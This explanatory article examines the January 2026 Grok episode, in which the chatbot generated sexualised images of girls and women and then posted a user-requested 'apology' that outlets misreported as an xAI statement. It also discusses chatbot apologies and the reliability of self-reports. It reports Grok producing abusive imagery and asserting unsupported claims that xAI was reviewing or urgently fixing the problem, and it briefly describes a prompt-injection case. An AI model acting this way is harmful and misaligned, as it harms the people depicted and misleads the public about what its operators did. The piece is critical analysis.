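# The Grok "apology" of January 2026 and its reporting as an xAI statement

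## What did Grok post, and what did xAI say?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, which in January 2026 also owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. At the turn of 2026, an X user asked Grok to write an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls that it had posted a few days earlier. Grok posted one in the first person under its own name, and many news outlets reported it as Grok's apology or as an admission by xAI. Nobody at xAI is known to have written or approved it. In those two weeks, the company and Musk published only jokes, warnings to users and, in the end, new restrictions on the chatbot.

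### A chatbot that answers in public

A large language model, the kind of program behind Grok, learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which. Given a prompt, the text a user supplies, it produces a likely continuation, a word or part of a word at a time. If the prompt asks for a recipe or an apology, the model produces text that looks like one. Molloy's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026) and Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* both explain the January episode this way.

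Anyone on X can tag Grok's account under another user's post, and Grok's answer appears publicly in the thread, whereas exchanges with most chatbots are private. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 such public exchanges from the spring of 2025. About four in five of the prompts were replies in existing threads, and more than half asked Grok for information or to check a claim. So a user who asks Grok what it did, and whether that was legal, is using it much as other people on X do. Most of Grok's answers reach few readers, but the apology had more than five million views, according to Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children*.

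All these answers appear under one account, whoever asked for them, and xAI has also used that account for its own announcements. In July 2025, after Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler, the company published a long apology there. It began "First off, we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced", according to Gold's CNN report, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The account name therefore does not show whether Grok or the company wrote a post. Below, "company statement" means words that a person with authority at xAI or X issued or approved, and "prompted apology" means the text that Grok produced because a user asked for an apology.

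### The wave of images

Many complaints began to arrive after X added an "edit image" button in late December 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. Users replied to other people's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the results. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of them as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger, and a manual search of that subset found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal clothing. The volume then rose steeply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from 31 December and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them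 were sexualised images of women. These counts come from the images themselves, so the evidence that Grok sexualised children does not depend on anything Grok wrote about it.

### The thread and the prompted apology

The image behind the apology is harder to document independently. Gizmodo reports that a user gave Grok a photograph of two young girls and asked for a version in "sexy underwear", but its source is a timeline that Grok generated at another user's request. The London Economic's *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026) says that a user whose account X has since suspended asked Grok to remove the girls' clothes. Both outlets give the date, 28 December 2025, only where they quote the apology.

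A different user found the image and asked Grok how old the girls were. Grok put them in their early to mid teens. The user also asked about the legal consequences of making such a picture. Grok's answer, dated 30 December, classed sexualised AI images of minors as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), illegal under US federal law. It listed prison terms of five to more than twenty years, fines of up to $250,000 and registration as a sex offender, and then discussed xAI's own position. After that, the user asked for the apology. Techdirt quotes the request as "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", while the Daily Beast, an American news site, reports that the user demanded a "sincere apology".

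Grok's reply opened with "Dear Community" and expressed deep regret for "an incident on Dec 28, 2025". According to the reply, Grok had responded to a user's prompt by making and sharing an AI image of two girls, with estimated ages of 12 to 16, in "sexualized attire". Grok wrote that this "violated ethical standards and potentially US laws on CSAM" and was "a failure in safeguards". The reply ended with "I'm sorry for any harm caused", "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues", and the signature "Sincerely, Grok".

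Much of this was already in the thread. The user's earlier questions had drawn out the girls' apparent ages and the possible breach of the law, and the user had then asked for an explanation and remorse. The claim that xAI was reviewing the matter was different, because it described what people at the company were doing and no company statement supported it. Ars Technica could not reach xAI for its article *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), published on 2 January. Its reporter looked through the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk and found no official acknowledgement of the problem.

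Sources disagree by a day on when the apology appeared, probably because of time zones. The London Economic, a British site, embeds the post with the date 1 January 2026, while The Daily Beast places it on Wednesday, which was 31 December. Bouchaud's report links to a Grok post that it describes as the chatbot's "public acknowledgement of abuse". X's post numbers encode the time of posting, and this one corresponds to 00:38 on 1 January in London, or 19:38 on 31 December in New York. Bouchaud does not quote the post, so it is not certain that it is the apology. But the two other Grok replies that the press quoted most date from Thursday and Friday in US time, so only the apology fits that Wednesday evening.

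### The other replies

On Thursday 1 January, a user asked Grok whether it had generated sexual pictures of minors. The reply began "I've reviewed recent interactions" and described "isolated cases" in which users had asked for and received images of "minors in minimal clothing". It included the phrase "like the example you referenced", which makes sense only as an answer to that user. According to the reply, xAI had safeguards and improvements were "ongoing". CP24's *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of minors in minimal clothing* (2026) mentions another answer from that day, which said that most such cases were preventable.

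Grok posted the line about "lapses in safeguards" on Friday morning, in reply to a user who, according to Landymore's *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children*, had spent several days flagging the images to it. The reply began, "We appreciate you raising this", and continued, "As noted, we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". It also said xAI was "committed to preventing such issues". CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* adds that the post included a link to the CyberTipline, a website for reporting the sexual exploitation of children. Of the three replies, this one reads most like a company statement because it uses "we", as xAI's real apology of July 2025 did. But "As noted" refers to a finding that xAI had not published anywhere, and Gizmodo warned at the time against reading the post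 as official.

The Daily Beast found that Grok told another user on the same Friday, "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis or intimate scenarios". Gizmodo guessed that someone could get Grok to defend the images with the right prompt. Techdirt found that a user had done so with a request below the apology for "a defiant non-apology". Grok's reply also began "Dear Community", but continued "Some folks got upset over an AI image I generated—big deal". It called the image "just pixels" and suggested that anyone who could not handle innovation log off. It said xAI was "revolutionizing tech, not babysitting sensitivities" and closed with "Unapologetically, Grok".

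Other users wanted the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the clownish *Star Wars* character. The London Economic embeds a version dated 2 January that starts "Meesa so sorry, community!" and keeps the date of the image, the estimated ages and the possible breach of US law. Within a few days, the account's texts had presented the company as sorry, unrepentant and innocent, so they could not all have been xAI's position.

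### What the company and its owner said

When Gizmodo, CBS News, the Daily Beast and the Associated Press wrote to xAI, each received the reply "Legacy Media Lies". The Associated Press article *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes the reply as automated. The Daily Beast also contacted xAI's safety team. An automatic message referred it to the child safety team, which did not immediately respond.

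Musk was posting throughout, but not about the girls. On 31 December he shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Conger and colleagues date the surge in requests to these posts. Grok had generated 311,762 images in the nine days before them, about a fourteenth of the number in the nine days after. Gizmodo places the rocket post within hours of the prompted apology. Musk commented "Kind hot ngl" (not gonna lie) on the rocket, and on Friday he followed it with a toaster in a bikini. When a writer on AI remarked that Grok's "viral image moment" had arrived and was a little different from an earlier craze for AI pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, Musk replied "Way funnier".

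The tone changed on Saturday 3 January, when Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Grok Users After CSAM Images* (2026) reproduces another post from that day, which read "We're not kidding". X's safety account said that X acted against illegal content, including CSAM, by removing it, permanently suspending accounts and working with governments and the police where necessary. It added that people who prompted Grok for such content would be treated like people who uploaded it. X's government affairs account repeated the position in a statement that ThePrint, an Indian news site, dates to Sunday. These are company statements in the full sense, and they blame users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the safety team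 did not apologise for the way Grok worked.

Over the following week, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement on the platform without mentioning the images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* counted at least 30 posts celebrating Grok that Musk published or reshared on 7 and 8 January, and reported no sign of remorse from him. X then limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and on 9 January according to Indicator.

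On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok, "Literally zero". This narrow denial could be true without covering the 28 December image, which by Grok's own description showed girls in sexualised clothing, or the images that Bouchaud found by hand, which mostly showed bikinis or transparent clothes. Huo reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Musk also challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, which several quickly did, and that he blamed lapses on "adversarial hacking".

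Later the same day, X announced that it had introduced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reported that the measures also applied to paying subscribers. X added location-based blocks on image generation and said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* judged the changes to be limited restrictions, not a fix for the whole platform. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

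None of this was an apology. The announcement of 14 January came closest, because blocking a function implied that the company thought something was wrong with it. It also answered Techdirt's complaint of the week before that there was no evidence of any change. But it expressed no regret, and it did not mention the two girls or the text that Grok had posted about them. The only report that X had admitted a fault came from officials describing what X had told them, not from a statement that X had published. On 11 January the Press Trust of India cited unnamed government sources who said that X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. ThePrint carried the story as *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026).

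## How did a prompted reply become company news?

Musk and X's safety account did not warn users about illegal images until Saturday 3 January. By then, many news outlets had reported an apology, or an acknowledgement of "lapses", based on posts that Grok had generated in reply to users. Some outlets attributed the posts to Grok and others to the company, and only a few explained that a user had asked for the apology.

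### Whose words, according to the press

The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026) mentions in its second paragraph, though not in its headline, that Grok posted the text "after a user asked for an apology". The Daily Beast's reporter also included the user's demand, but the headline was *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. X had admitted nothing and, according to the same story, had not immediately responded to a request for comment.

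Other outlets were more careful. The London Economic set out the series of questions that led to the apology, and Gizmodo noted xAI's silence in its subheading. Ars Technica put "apology" in quotation marks and stated that Grok had generated it at a user's request and that xAI had not posted it. Even so, the article's first sentence describes Grok as "admitting" that it made the images.

A larger group of outlets presented Grok as the speaker and left out the request. Molloy's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* quotes Newsweek's headline as "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Ball's (2026) *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, an analysis for the website Tech Policy Press, gives the start of CNBC's headline as "Musk's Grok AI bot is fixing safeguard 'lapses'". Christopher's Los Angeles Times article, *Elon Musk company bot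 apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children*, reported that the chatbot "posted an apology". Fatimah's (2026) DW article, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, said that Grok "is searching for solutions", which presents one sentence in a reply as something Grok was doing.

These attributions are accurate in a narrow sense, since Grok's account did post the words. But a reader who does not know that Grok answers whoever tags it will assume that it posted them unprompted. CBS News said this explicitly, writing that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility", although Grok produced the text only because a user had asked for it.

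Some outlets went further and attributed the reply to the company. A subheading in the Guardian, which Ball quotes, read "xAI says it is working to improve systems after lapses in safeguards". The security firm Malwarebytes, in *Grok apologizes for creating image of young girls in "sexualized attire"* (2026), stated as fact that xAI "is reviewing the incident". Three days earlier, Ars Technica had searched the company's feeds and found no such statement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism After Grok Chatbox is Used to Create Sexualised* (2026) attributed the apology to "the people behind" the chatbot. The same article cites The Hill for the claim that X had suspended "the Grok account". The Hill had written that X had suspended the account that generated the image, evidently meaning the user's, and Grok's own account continued to post.

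Some people whom reporters asked for a reaction also attributed Grok's words to xAI. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told CBS News that "xAI saying" the cases were isolated minimised the harm. "Isolated" was Grok's word, from a reply to a user on Thursday, and nobody at xAI is known to have taken that position.

### The route through Reuters

News agencies sell their reports to other outlets, which print or rework them, so one agency's wording can reach readers under many outlets' names. Reuters published its first story on Friday 2 January, with a headline that began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'". Several clients ran it, including CP24, and another client's copy is timestamped 8:29 AM.

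The Reuters story mostly quoted Grok's replies from Thursday and Friday. It distinguished Grok from xAI and ended with the company's dismissive answer to an email from Reuters. But it identified only one of the posts as a reply to a user, and it did not report what any user had asked. It also included the sentence "Grok gave no further details", a stock phrase for a spokesperson who declines to elaborate.

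A second Reuters version from the same day, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny over sexualized images of women* (2026), called Grok's posts "sometimes contradictory" and set the reply about lapses beside the defiant "big deal" reply. This gave readers a much better idea of how much weight the posts deserved. But the same version made the opposite mistake with the company's email, attributing the automatic reply to "an xAI representative."

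For the fullest version of the story, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), Reuters reporters counted requests to Grok themselves. In ten minutes on Friday, they found 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis, and Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases. They interviewed a musician in Rio de Janeiro whose New Year's Eve photograph users had altered in this way, and they identified several sexualised images of children. The story no longer included Grok's sentences about lapses, which were unnecessary because the reporters had observed what the chatbot was doing.

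By then the first version was spreading. Tech Digest, a Nigerian site, evidently reworked it, since its article repeats the same details and credits Reuters with the email to xAI. But Tech Digest attributed the chatbot's words to the company. Its article opens with xAI itself acknowledging lapses, and it uses "the company said" for the "urgently fixing" line, which Reuters had attributed to Grok. Further down, the article still reports xAI's three-word reply to Reuters, which is hard to reconcile with its opening.

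Ball gives Reuters a larger role, saying its journalists had the company's stock reply, saw the "Dear Community" post, and apparently took it for a fuller statement. Other outlets then adapted the Reuters report. But none of the three versions that survive in client copies quotes the "Dear Community" post. The first headline combines "minors in minimal clothing", from Thursday's reply, with "lapses", from Friday's. The apology contains the similar phrase "a failure in safeguards", so Ball may have confused the posts, or Reuters may have issued another version that no known client copy preserves.

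Reuters probably did not supply the apology stories. The Hill, the Daily Beast and the Los Angeles Times all quoted a text that does not appear in the known versions of the Reuters story, and they could read it on X. Reuters is a more likely source for the reports about "lapses". DW credited Reuters and Agence France-Presse, and Tech Digest's wording shows that it drew on Reuters. CNBC and the Guardian may have followed Reuters, as Ball believes, or read Grok's Friday reply themselves.

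At least once, the reporting was circular. Mediaite's *Musk's Grok Says It Created Images Of 'Minors In Minimal Clothing'* quotes a Friday post in which Grok cited "recent reports from sources like The Guardian" about lapses in its safeguards. The Guardian's subheading had attributed the news of those lapses to xAI, which had announced none. Mediaite then presented Grok's summary of the press as the chatbot acknowledging the problem. A reader would have counted the Guardian and Grok as two sources, although each relied on the other.

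### Rewrites, but few corrections

Reuters is the only outlet the critics say amended its story. It replaced the headline and most of the text, but the copy of the later version in Malaysia's *The Star* carries no correction notice. A reader who saw on Friday morning that fixes were under way would not have learned from that copy that xAI had never announced any. Reuters could answer that its first version correctly attributed every sentence to Grok, so there was nothing to correct.

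Bloomberg may have made a similar change. Its story is headlined *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026), but the web address contains the words "after lapses in safeguards", which suggests an earlier headline used Grok's phrase. The published text describes the images in Bloomberg's own voice.

An agency's rewrite often does not reach the copies its clients have already published. The first Reuters text, which CP24 ran, was still on the website of Pakistan's *Express Tribune* under a page header dated 31 March 2026. Techdirt found on 7 January that most of the misleading headlines were still online. The stories by CBS News, Mediaite, Malwarebytes and IBTimes UK carry no correction notice, and neither do the republished copies of The Hill's and the Los Angeles Times' articles.

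Some later coverage was better. On 6 January, an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) took the company's position from the automatic reply and from X's safety account. It added that X had not denied that the images existed.

### The July 2025 apology

Reporters had reason to think that the Grok account might speak for xAI, because the company had used it in July 2025 to apologise for Grok's praise of Hitler. Gold credited that apology to xAI. Maginative (2025), a newsletter on AI, noted the ambiguity at the time, adding a postscript that the posts came from the Grok account but appeared to be an official statement and not an AI-generated explanation.

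Christopher's article shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of post. Christopher attributes the January apology to the chatbot and, a few paragraphs later, writes that "the company apologized" over the antisemitic posts. Both attributions are correct, but the article doesn't explain that the two apologies, posted from the same account, had different authors.

The texts are not much alike. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces large parts of the July statement. The company dated the fault to an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought old instructions back into use and stayed live for 16 hours. Staff then ran "ablations", experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to find which part causes a behaviour, and traced the behaviour to particular lines, including one that told Grok to reply "just like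 a human". Willison (2025) quoted these lines at length. The company said that it had removed the old code and would publish Grok's new system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's request, and outsiders could check at least part of what it said.

The January apology gives no cause and no fix, only the unsupported claim that xAI was reviewing the matter. That difference should have made a reporter suspicious, but it could not have proved who wrote the text, because a language model can also generate convincing times and technical causes, particularly if a user asks for them.

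Grammar helps a little in telling company statements from Grok's replies. In July the company wrote of "our investigation" and called the chatbot "the @grok system". An earlier company post on the account, in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), also referred to Grok in the third person. The prompted apology has "I generated". But the word "we" doesn't prove that the company wrote a post, because Grok uses it too. Engadget also quotes an ordinary Grok reply from the days after the July apology, in which the chatbot told a user that "we fixed a bug" and referred to itself as "me" in the same sentence. The Friday reply of January 2026 also uses "we", in "we've identified lapses".

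The surest check was to open the thread. X shows the post that a reply answers, so the user's request was visible above the apology, and the defiant version was in the replies below. A reporter who read the thread would have seen two incompatible positions, each written at a user's request.

Reporters could also ask the company, and one newsroom reported doing so. CTVNews.ca, the site of a Canadian broadcaster, asked xAI whether a spokesperson had written the statement on Grok's account or whether it was AI-generated. CTV got the same automatic reply as everybody else, which left it unable to confirm any author. CP24 reported that reply at the end of the Reuters text, under a headline that still read "Grok says".

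### The critics and the case for the reporters

Within days, Molloy argued that the phrase "Grok says" leads people to believe that someone at xAI has identified the problem and is dealing with it, when the company's only communication was an insult. The essay proposed two other headlines, "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" and "Musk's AI Company Refuses Comment After Chatbot Generates Child Abuse Images". Neither relies on Grok's statements about itself. Reporters could have supported the second with their own work, since The Daily Beast had reviewed screenshots of Grok complying with requests to undress a 14-year-old actress.

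Writing in Techdirt, Mike Masnick called the coverage malpractice, mainly because it left out the prompt. The climate writer Ketan Joshi collected examples on Bluesky, including "Grok apologizes" and "Elon Musk's AI chatbot blames". Joshi believes such phrases take responsibility away from the people who built and run the software, according to Literary Hub's *Stop anthropomorphizing lines of code*.

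Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, compared the reports to quoting headlines from a page of Google search results as Google's official response to a scandal. The comparison captures the difference between a product's output and a company's position, but it is a little unfair to the reporters because xAI had used Grok's account for an official apology.

The critics also faulted outlets that had done better than the rest. Lorenz's list of those that quoted Grok as apologising includes The Hill, which disclosed the user's request, and Ars Technica, which said explicitly that xAI had not posted the text. Techdirt criticised the Daily Beast, which deserved it for its headline, although the article mentioned the user's demand. Molloy made the same mistake in an essay criticising it. The essay complains that xAI blames "unauthorized modifications" or "lapses in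 safeguards" after every scandal, but in January the second phrase came from Grok rather than xAI.

The technology journalist Casey Newton had some sympathy for the reporters. Newton told Lorenz that they had approached the company, received abuse in reply, and concluded that "the only response we have is this Grok reply". Newsrooms normally ask the subject of a damaging story for a response and print it. xAI gave them no usable response, so they printed a contrite paragraph from a company account instead.

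Ball offers a related explanation, that journalists expected an official statement and found something phrased like one on an account that looked official. Ball includes Tech Policy Press among the outlets that made the mistake. Jim Everett, a researcher at the University of Kent who studies trust in AI, told Ball that lack of time and competing demands affect how far people trust such systems, even when they know the risks. Both explanations are plausible, and they explain the error better than ignorance of the technology does, since several of these newsrooms have specialist technology staff. They do not excuse leaving out the prompt, which The Hill mentioned in half a sentence while working under the same pressure.

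IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* (2026) calls the text a "formal apology" and dates it to 28 December, although the post embedded in the article shows 1 January. Most of the article consists of replies from the public, and some of these X users recognised that Grok's apology was not a statement from the company. One asked, "Shouldn't this apology come from Elon Musk?"

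### Rules for quoting a chatbot

None of these critics cited a newsroom rule or stylebook entry on quoting chatbots that the headlines had broken. Molloy came closest, with the line "When you need a corporate statement, you contact the corporation." Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, described a personal practice to Ball. Bryson writes that models "generate output" rather than "say" things, and searches each draft for accidental uses of "AI" as a noun.

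A workable rule would require reports to disclose the prompt, the account, and whether anyone at the company has confirmed the words. Changing the verb would not have been enough here, because readers of "Grok generated an apology" would still have to guess who asked for it and whether xAI agreed. They would have learned nearly everything from "Grok said" if the report had also included the user's request and the company's refusal to comment.

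At least one outlet was still reporting Grok's replies as news that summer. On 18 August 2026 IBTimes UK published *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means planting text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. According to the article, users had manipulated Grok into accusing Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and into calling for his assassination, and the chatbot had repeated inflammatory text from their profiles. The headline and opening sentence nevertheless presented the chatbot's explanation of the fault as the news. This is one headline from an outlet that had made the mistake before, so it doesn't show how common the mistake was across the press.

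## Can a chatbot apologise, or report on its own failures?

Techdirt objected to the headlines on the grounds that a language model can neither apologise nor confess. These claims need separate arguments, because whether someone is sorry does not determine whether their account is accurate. A press officer, for example, can describe a fault accurately without feeling remorse. So even if Grok's "Dear Community" reply was not an apology, it might still have been evidence about the image or about xAI, which would have given reporters a reason to quote it.

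### What an apology requires

Philosophers treat an apology as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like making a promise. Bennett (2022), in *What Goes On When We Apologize?*, argues that the practice rests on a belief that apologies change the moral situation, giving people new reasons to treat the wrongdoer differently. Writers differ on the exact conditions, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing agreement that the speaker must acknowledge that the incident happened and was inappropriate, recognise responsibility for it, and express regret and remorse.

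*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) applies the philosopher Nick Smith's more demanding list to chatbots. The list gives twelve features of what Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. For example, the speaker must have the standing to accept blame and must commit to reform and redress. The apology must reach the victim, and the speaker must mean it, "rather than just saying what they have been told to say".

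Standing to apologise belongs to whoever has to answer for the wrong, which here meant the user who requested the picture and the company that decided which requests Grok would refuse. Grok's reply looks strongest as an apology where it appears to accept responsibility, using the first person ("I generated and shared") and calling the image a failure. That wording could not transfer the user's or the company's share of the blame to Grok.

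The reply's regret is strong at first ("I deeply regret"), but the later phrase "any harm caused" leaves open whether there was any harm. The reply is addressed to a "Community", not the two girls, and there is no sign that it reached them or their parents. It makes no promise in the first person. The only sentence about the future concerns xAI, and in the following days Grok continued to undress people in photographs for anyone who asked. As for sincerity, a user had told Grok what to write, and another user then got it to write the opposite.

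Some of these faults would have made the text a bad apology even if an xAI executive had signed it. It was addressed to a "Community", referred to "any harm caused" and offered no redress.

Smith treats the list as a benchmark, so a text can lack several features and still be a lesser kind of apology. A bank's recorded message that it is sorry for the delay has hardly any of them. Magnus and colleagues call this a rote apology and argue that a chatbot can never offer more. In their view an apology expresses a first-person attitude, and a chatbot produces "I" only because its training text is full of people writing "I". They also argue that an apology repairs a relationship between parties who can hold each other to account and deliberately change their conduct, which a chatbot cannot do.

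They add that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint has any basis. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* demonstrates this. In a new conversation, the blog's author complained about ChatGPT's earlier advice on hiring a giraffe. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised. It also apologised for telling the author to plant radishes too late, and explained the reasoning behind this imaginary advice.

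The general argument is open to dispute. It relies partly on the premise that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, but Magnus and colleagues themselves cite two philosophers, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think advanced models probably have something at least a little like beliefs. It also relies on chatbots' poor memory between conversations, which has already improved in some versions.

Even if Grok did feel remorse, it could not commit itself to refusing the next such request, because xAI would still control the training, instructions and filters that determine what Grok refuses. This case against Grok's reply does not depend on either of the earlier premises or on whether AI systems have experiences.

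A more modest proposal is to treat a chatbot's apology as useful make-believe. Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that pretending a chatbot makes factual assertions can be useful because it can lead a user to true information. An apology could be informative in the same way if a chatbot apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and declined to apologise when it had made none. The tone of Grok's replies depended instead on what the user told it to write.

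### Speaking for a company

Companies cannot feel remorse either, at least not as people do, but they often apologise through spokespeople. Perhaps Grok was xAI's spokesperson. Ludwig explains in *Proxy Assertion* how such speech works. One party, the principal, must authorise another to speak on its behalf, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know who has the authority. When both conditions hold, the spokesperson's words commit the principal roughly as if it had spoken itself, even if the spokesperson does not believe them.

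This account allows for a chatbot whose statements bind its owner. For example, a company could announce that its chatbot's answers on refunds are the company's own, and customers could then rely on them. Ludwig writes about human spokespeople, who exercise their own agency in the role, so a strict reader might call the chatbot a channel rather than a proxy, but the company would have committed itself either way.

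There is no sign that xAI gave Grok authority to apologise on its behalf. By running a public chatbot, xAI permitted Grok to answer users, but that permission is much narrower than permission to state the company's position on a possible crime. Ludwig also holds that a principal, here xAI, asserts only what it intended to convey or what follows straightforwardly from that, and nobody at xAI could have intended both the contrite text and the "big deal" text.

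The audience also lacked the relevant knowledge. xAI had used the Grok account to post its own apology in July 2025, but that did not make Grok a spokesperson on later occasions.

xAI's silence is the best argument on the other side. Ludwig suggests that when a spokesperson goes too far, and the principal clearly knows and has had a chance to object, people may often take silence as endorsement. xAI never disowned the apology, although reporters were asking about it. But this rule presupposes someone who already holds the role of spokesperson. Applied to Grok, it would also have xAI endorsing the defiant reply, which the company did not disown either.

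xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from April, warn that Grok's output may not represent xAI's views. The October version, in which the company calls itself SpaceXSI, keeps the warning. Both versions postdate the apology and leave the use of Grok on X to X's own terms, so they are only weak evidence of the position in January. An undated help page from X is more direct. It tells users that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information" and encourages them to verify what they receive. Few companies would introduce a spokesperson that way.

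The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, use a broader idea of proxy speech. They hold that language systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. On that view, the apology might belong to xAI's engineers even if nobody approved it. This may help decide who is responsible for a chatbot's output, but it cannot identify a company's position, because Grok's non-apology would belong to the engineers too.

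Löhr rejects proxy accounts for a different reason. If a home assistant that is still learning from its owner wrongly reports that the sun is shining, the owner has no real complaint against the manufacturer, which did not control that sentence. Löhr concludes that people may have to widen their notion of responsibility to include the chatbot itself. The example fits Grok poorly because xAI ran Grok centrally for everyone on X, and the image function changed when the company chose to change it. Löhr also accepts that companies are responsible for a chatbot's racist or sexist remarks.

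### What Grok could have known

The reply could still have contained information. Its value depends on where each claim could have come from, since a model can repeat its input, infer something from it, or fill a gap with whatever usually comes next in such a text.

| Claim in the apology | Possible source |
|---|---|
| Grok made and shared an image of two young girls at a user's request | The image and the posts around it |
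| The date, 28 December | The date on the original post |
| The girls looked 12 to 16 | Grok's earlier answer to the same user |
| The image may have broken US law | Grok's earlier answer to the same user |
| There was "a failure in safeguards" | Inference from the fact that the image existed |
| "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues" | None visible |

The first four claims added almost nothing to the thread. The ages were a guess from a picture, and repeating the guess in an apology did not make it more reliable. A reporter could have checked the summary of the law with a lawyer. The statement that Grok had made the image was no stronger evidence than the image itself, which a reporter could look at.

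Anyone who saw the image and knew that xAI's rules forbade sexualising children could have inferred "a failure in safeguards" without inside information. The phrase also goes further than the evidence, because it implies that xAI had a safeguard against such requests and that it broke down. The image was equally consistent with a filter that was too weak by design or with no filter at all. Which of these was true matters a good deal when judging the company, and Grok's reply offered no evidence on it.

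The claim about a review made the text newsworthy, but it has the weakest support. Grok could evidently draw on news reports, since it cited the Guardian on Friday, but xAI had not announced a review. Companies in trouble usually say they are reviewing the matter, so a model asked for an apology is likely to produce that sentence whether or not it is true. The claim may have been true by coincidence. X restricted the image function a week later, but that does not show that on New Year's Eve Grok had any information about a review.

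Friday's reply went further, promising that "we" were "urgently fixing" the lapses. The images were still visible when Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* reported the reply. On Tuesday 6 January, four days after the promise, Matt Burgess and Maddy Varner of WIRED reviewed Grok's public output. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, they found that Grok had published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes.

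Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a higher figure than WIRED's. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of the account's images early that week and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", or roughly 560 every five minutes. The two figures are compatible because WIRED gave a minimum and counted only images of women.

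Neither count proves the promise was false. Grok's reply was about illegal images of children, which the counts do not separate out, and engineers may have been working on a fix they had not yet released. But users were still having Grok undress people in photographs at a very high rate, so a reader who took "urgently fixing" to mean the problem was nearly over would have been wrong.

### The suspension of August 2025

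Reporters had a recent precedent for Grok explaining a company decision. X briefly suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025, and users asked Grok why after it returned. According to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), Grok replied that the suspension came after it said Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and it cited the International Court of Justice, the United Nations and Amnesty International. In since-deleted posts quoted by The Hill, Grok also said that X had flagged the comments under its rules on hateful conduct.

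Grok's account of its suspension was detailed and plausible, and it cited named authorities, but Gizmodo found that Grok had given at least three contradictory explanations. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

Musk had an interest in playing down the Gaza story, so his word does not settle why X suspended the account. His remark that Grok did not know the reason is easier to accept, because Grok's explanations contradicted one another and could not all have come from knowledge of the decision. Musk, who owns xAI, made that remark publicly less than five months before the apology, so a reporter could have quoted it beside "xAI is reviewing".

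### Experiments on self-reports

Researchers have tested whether language models can report on themselves, and the results are mixed.

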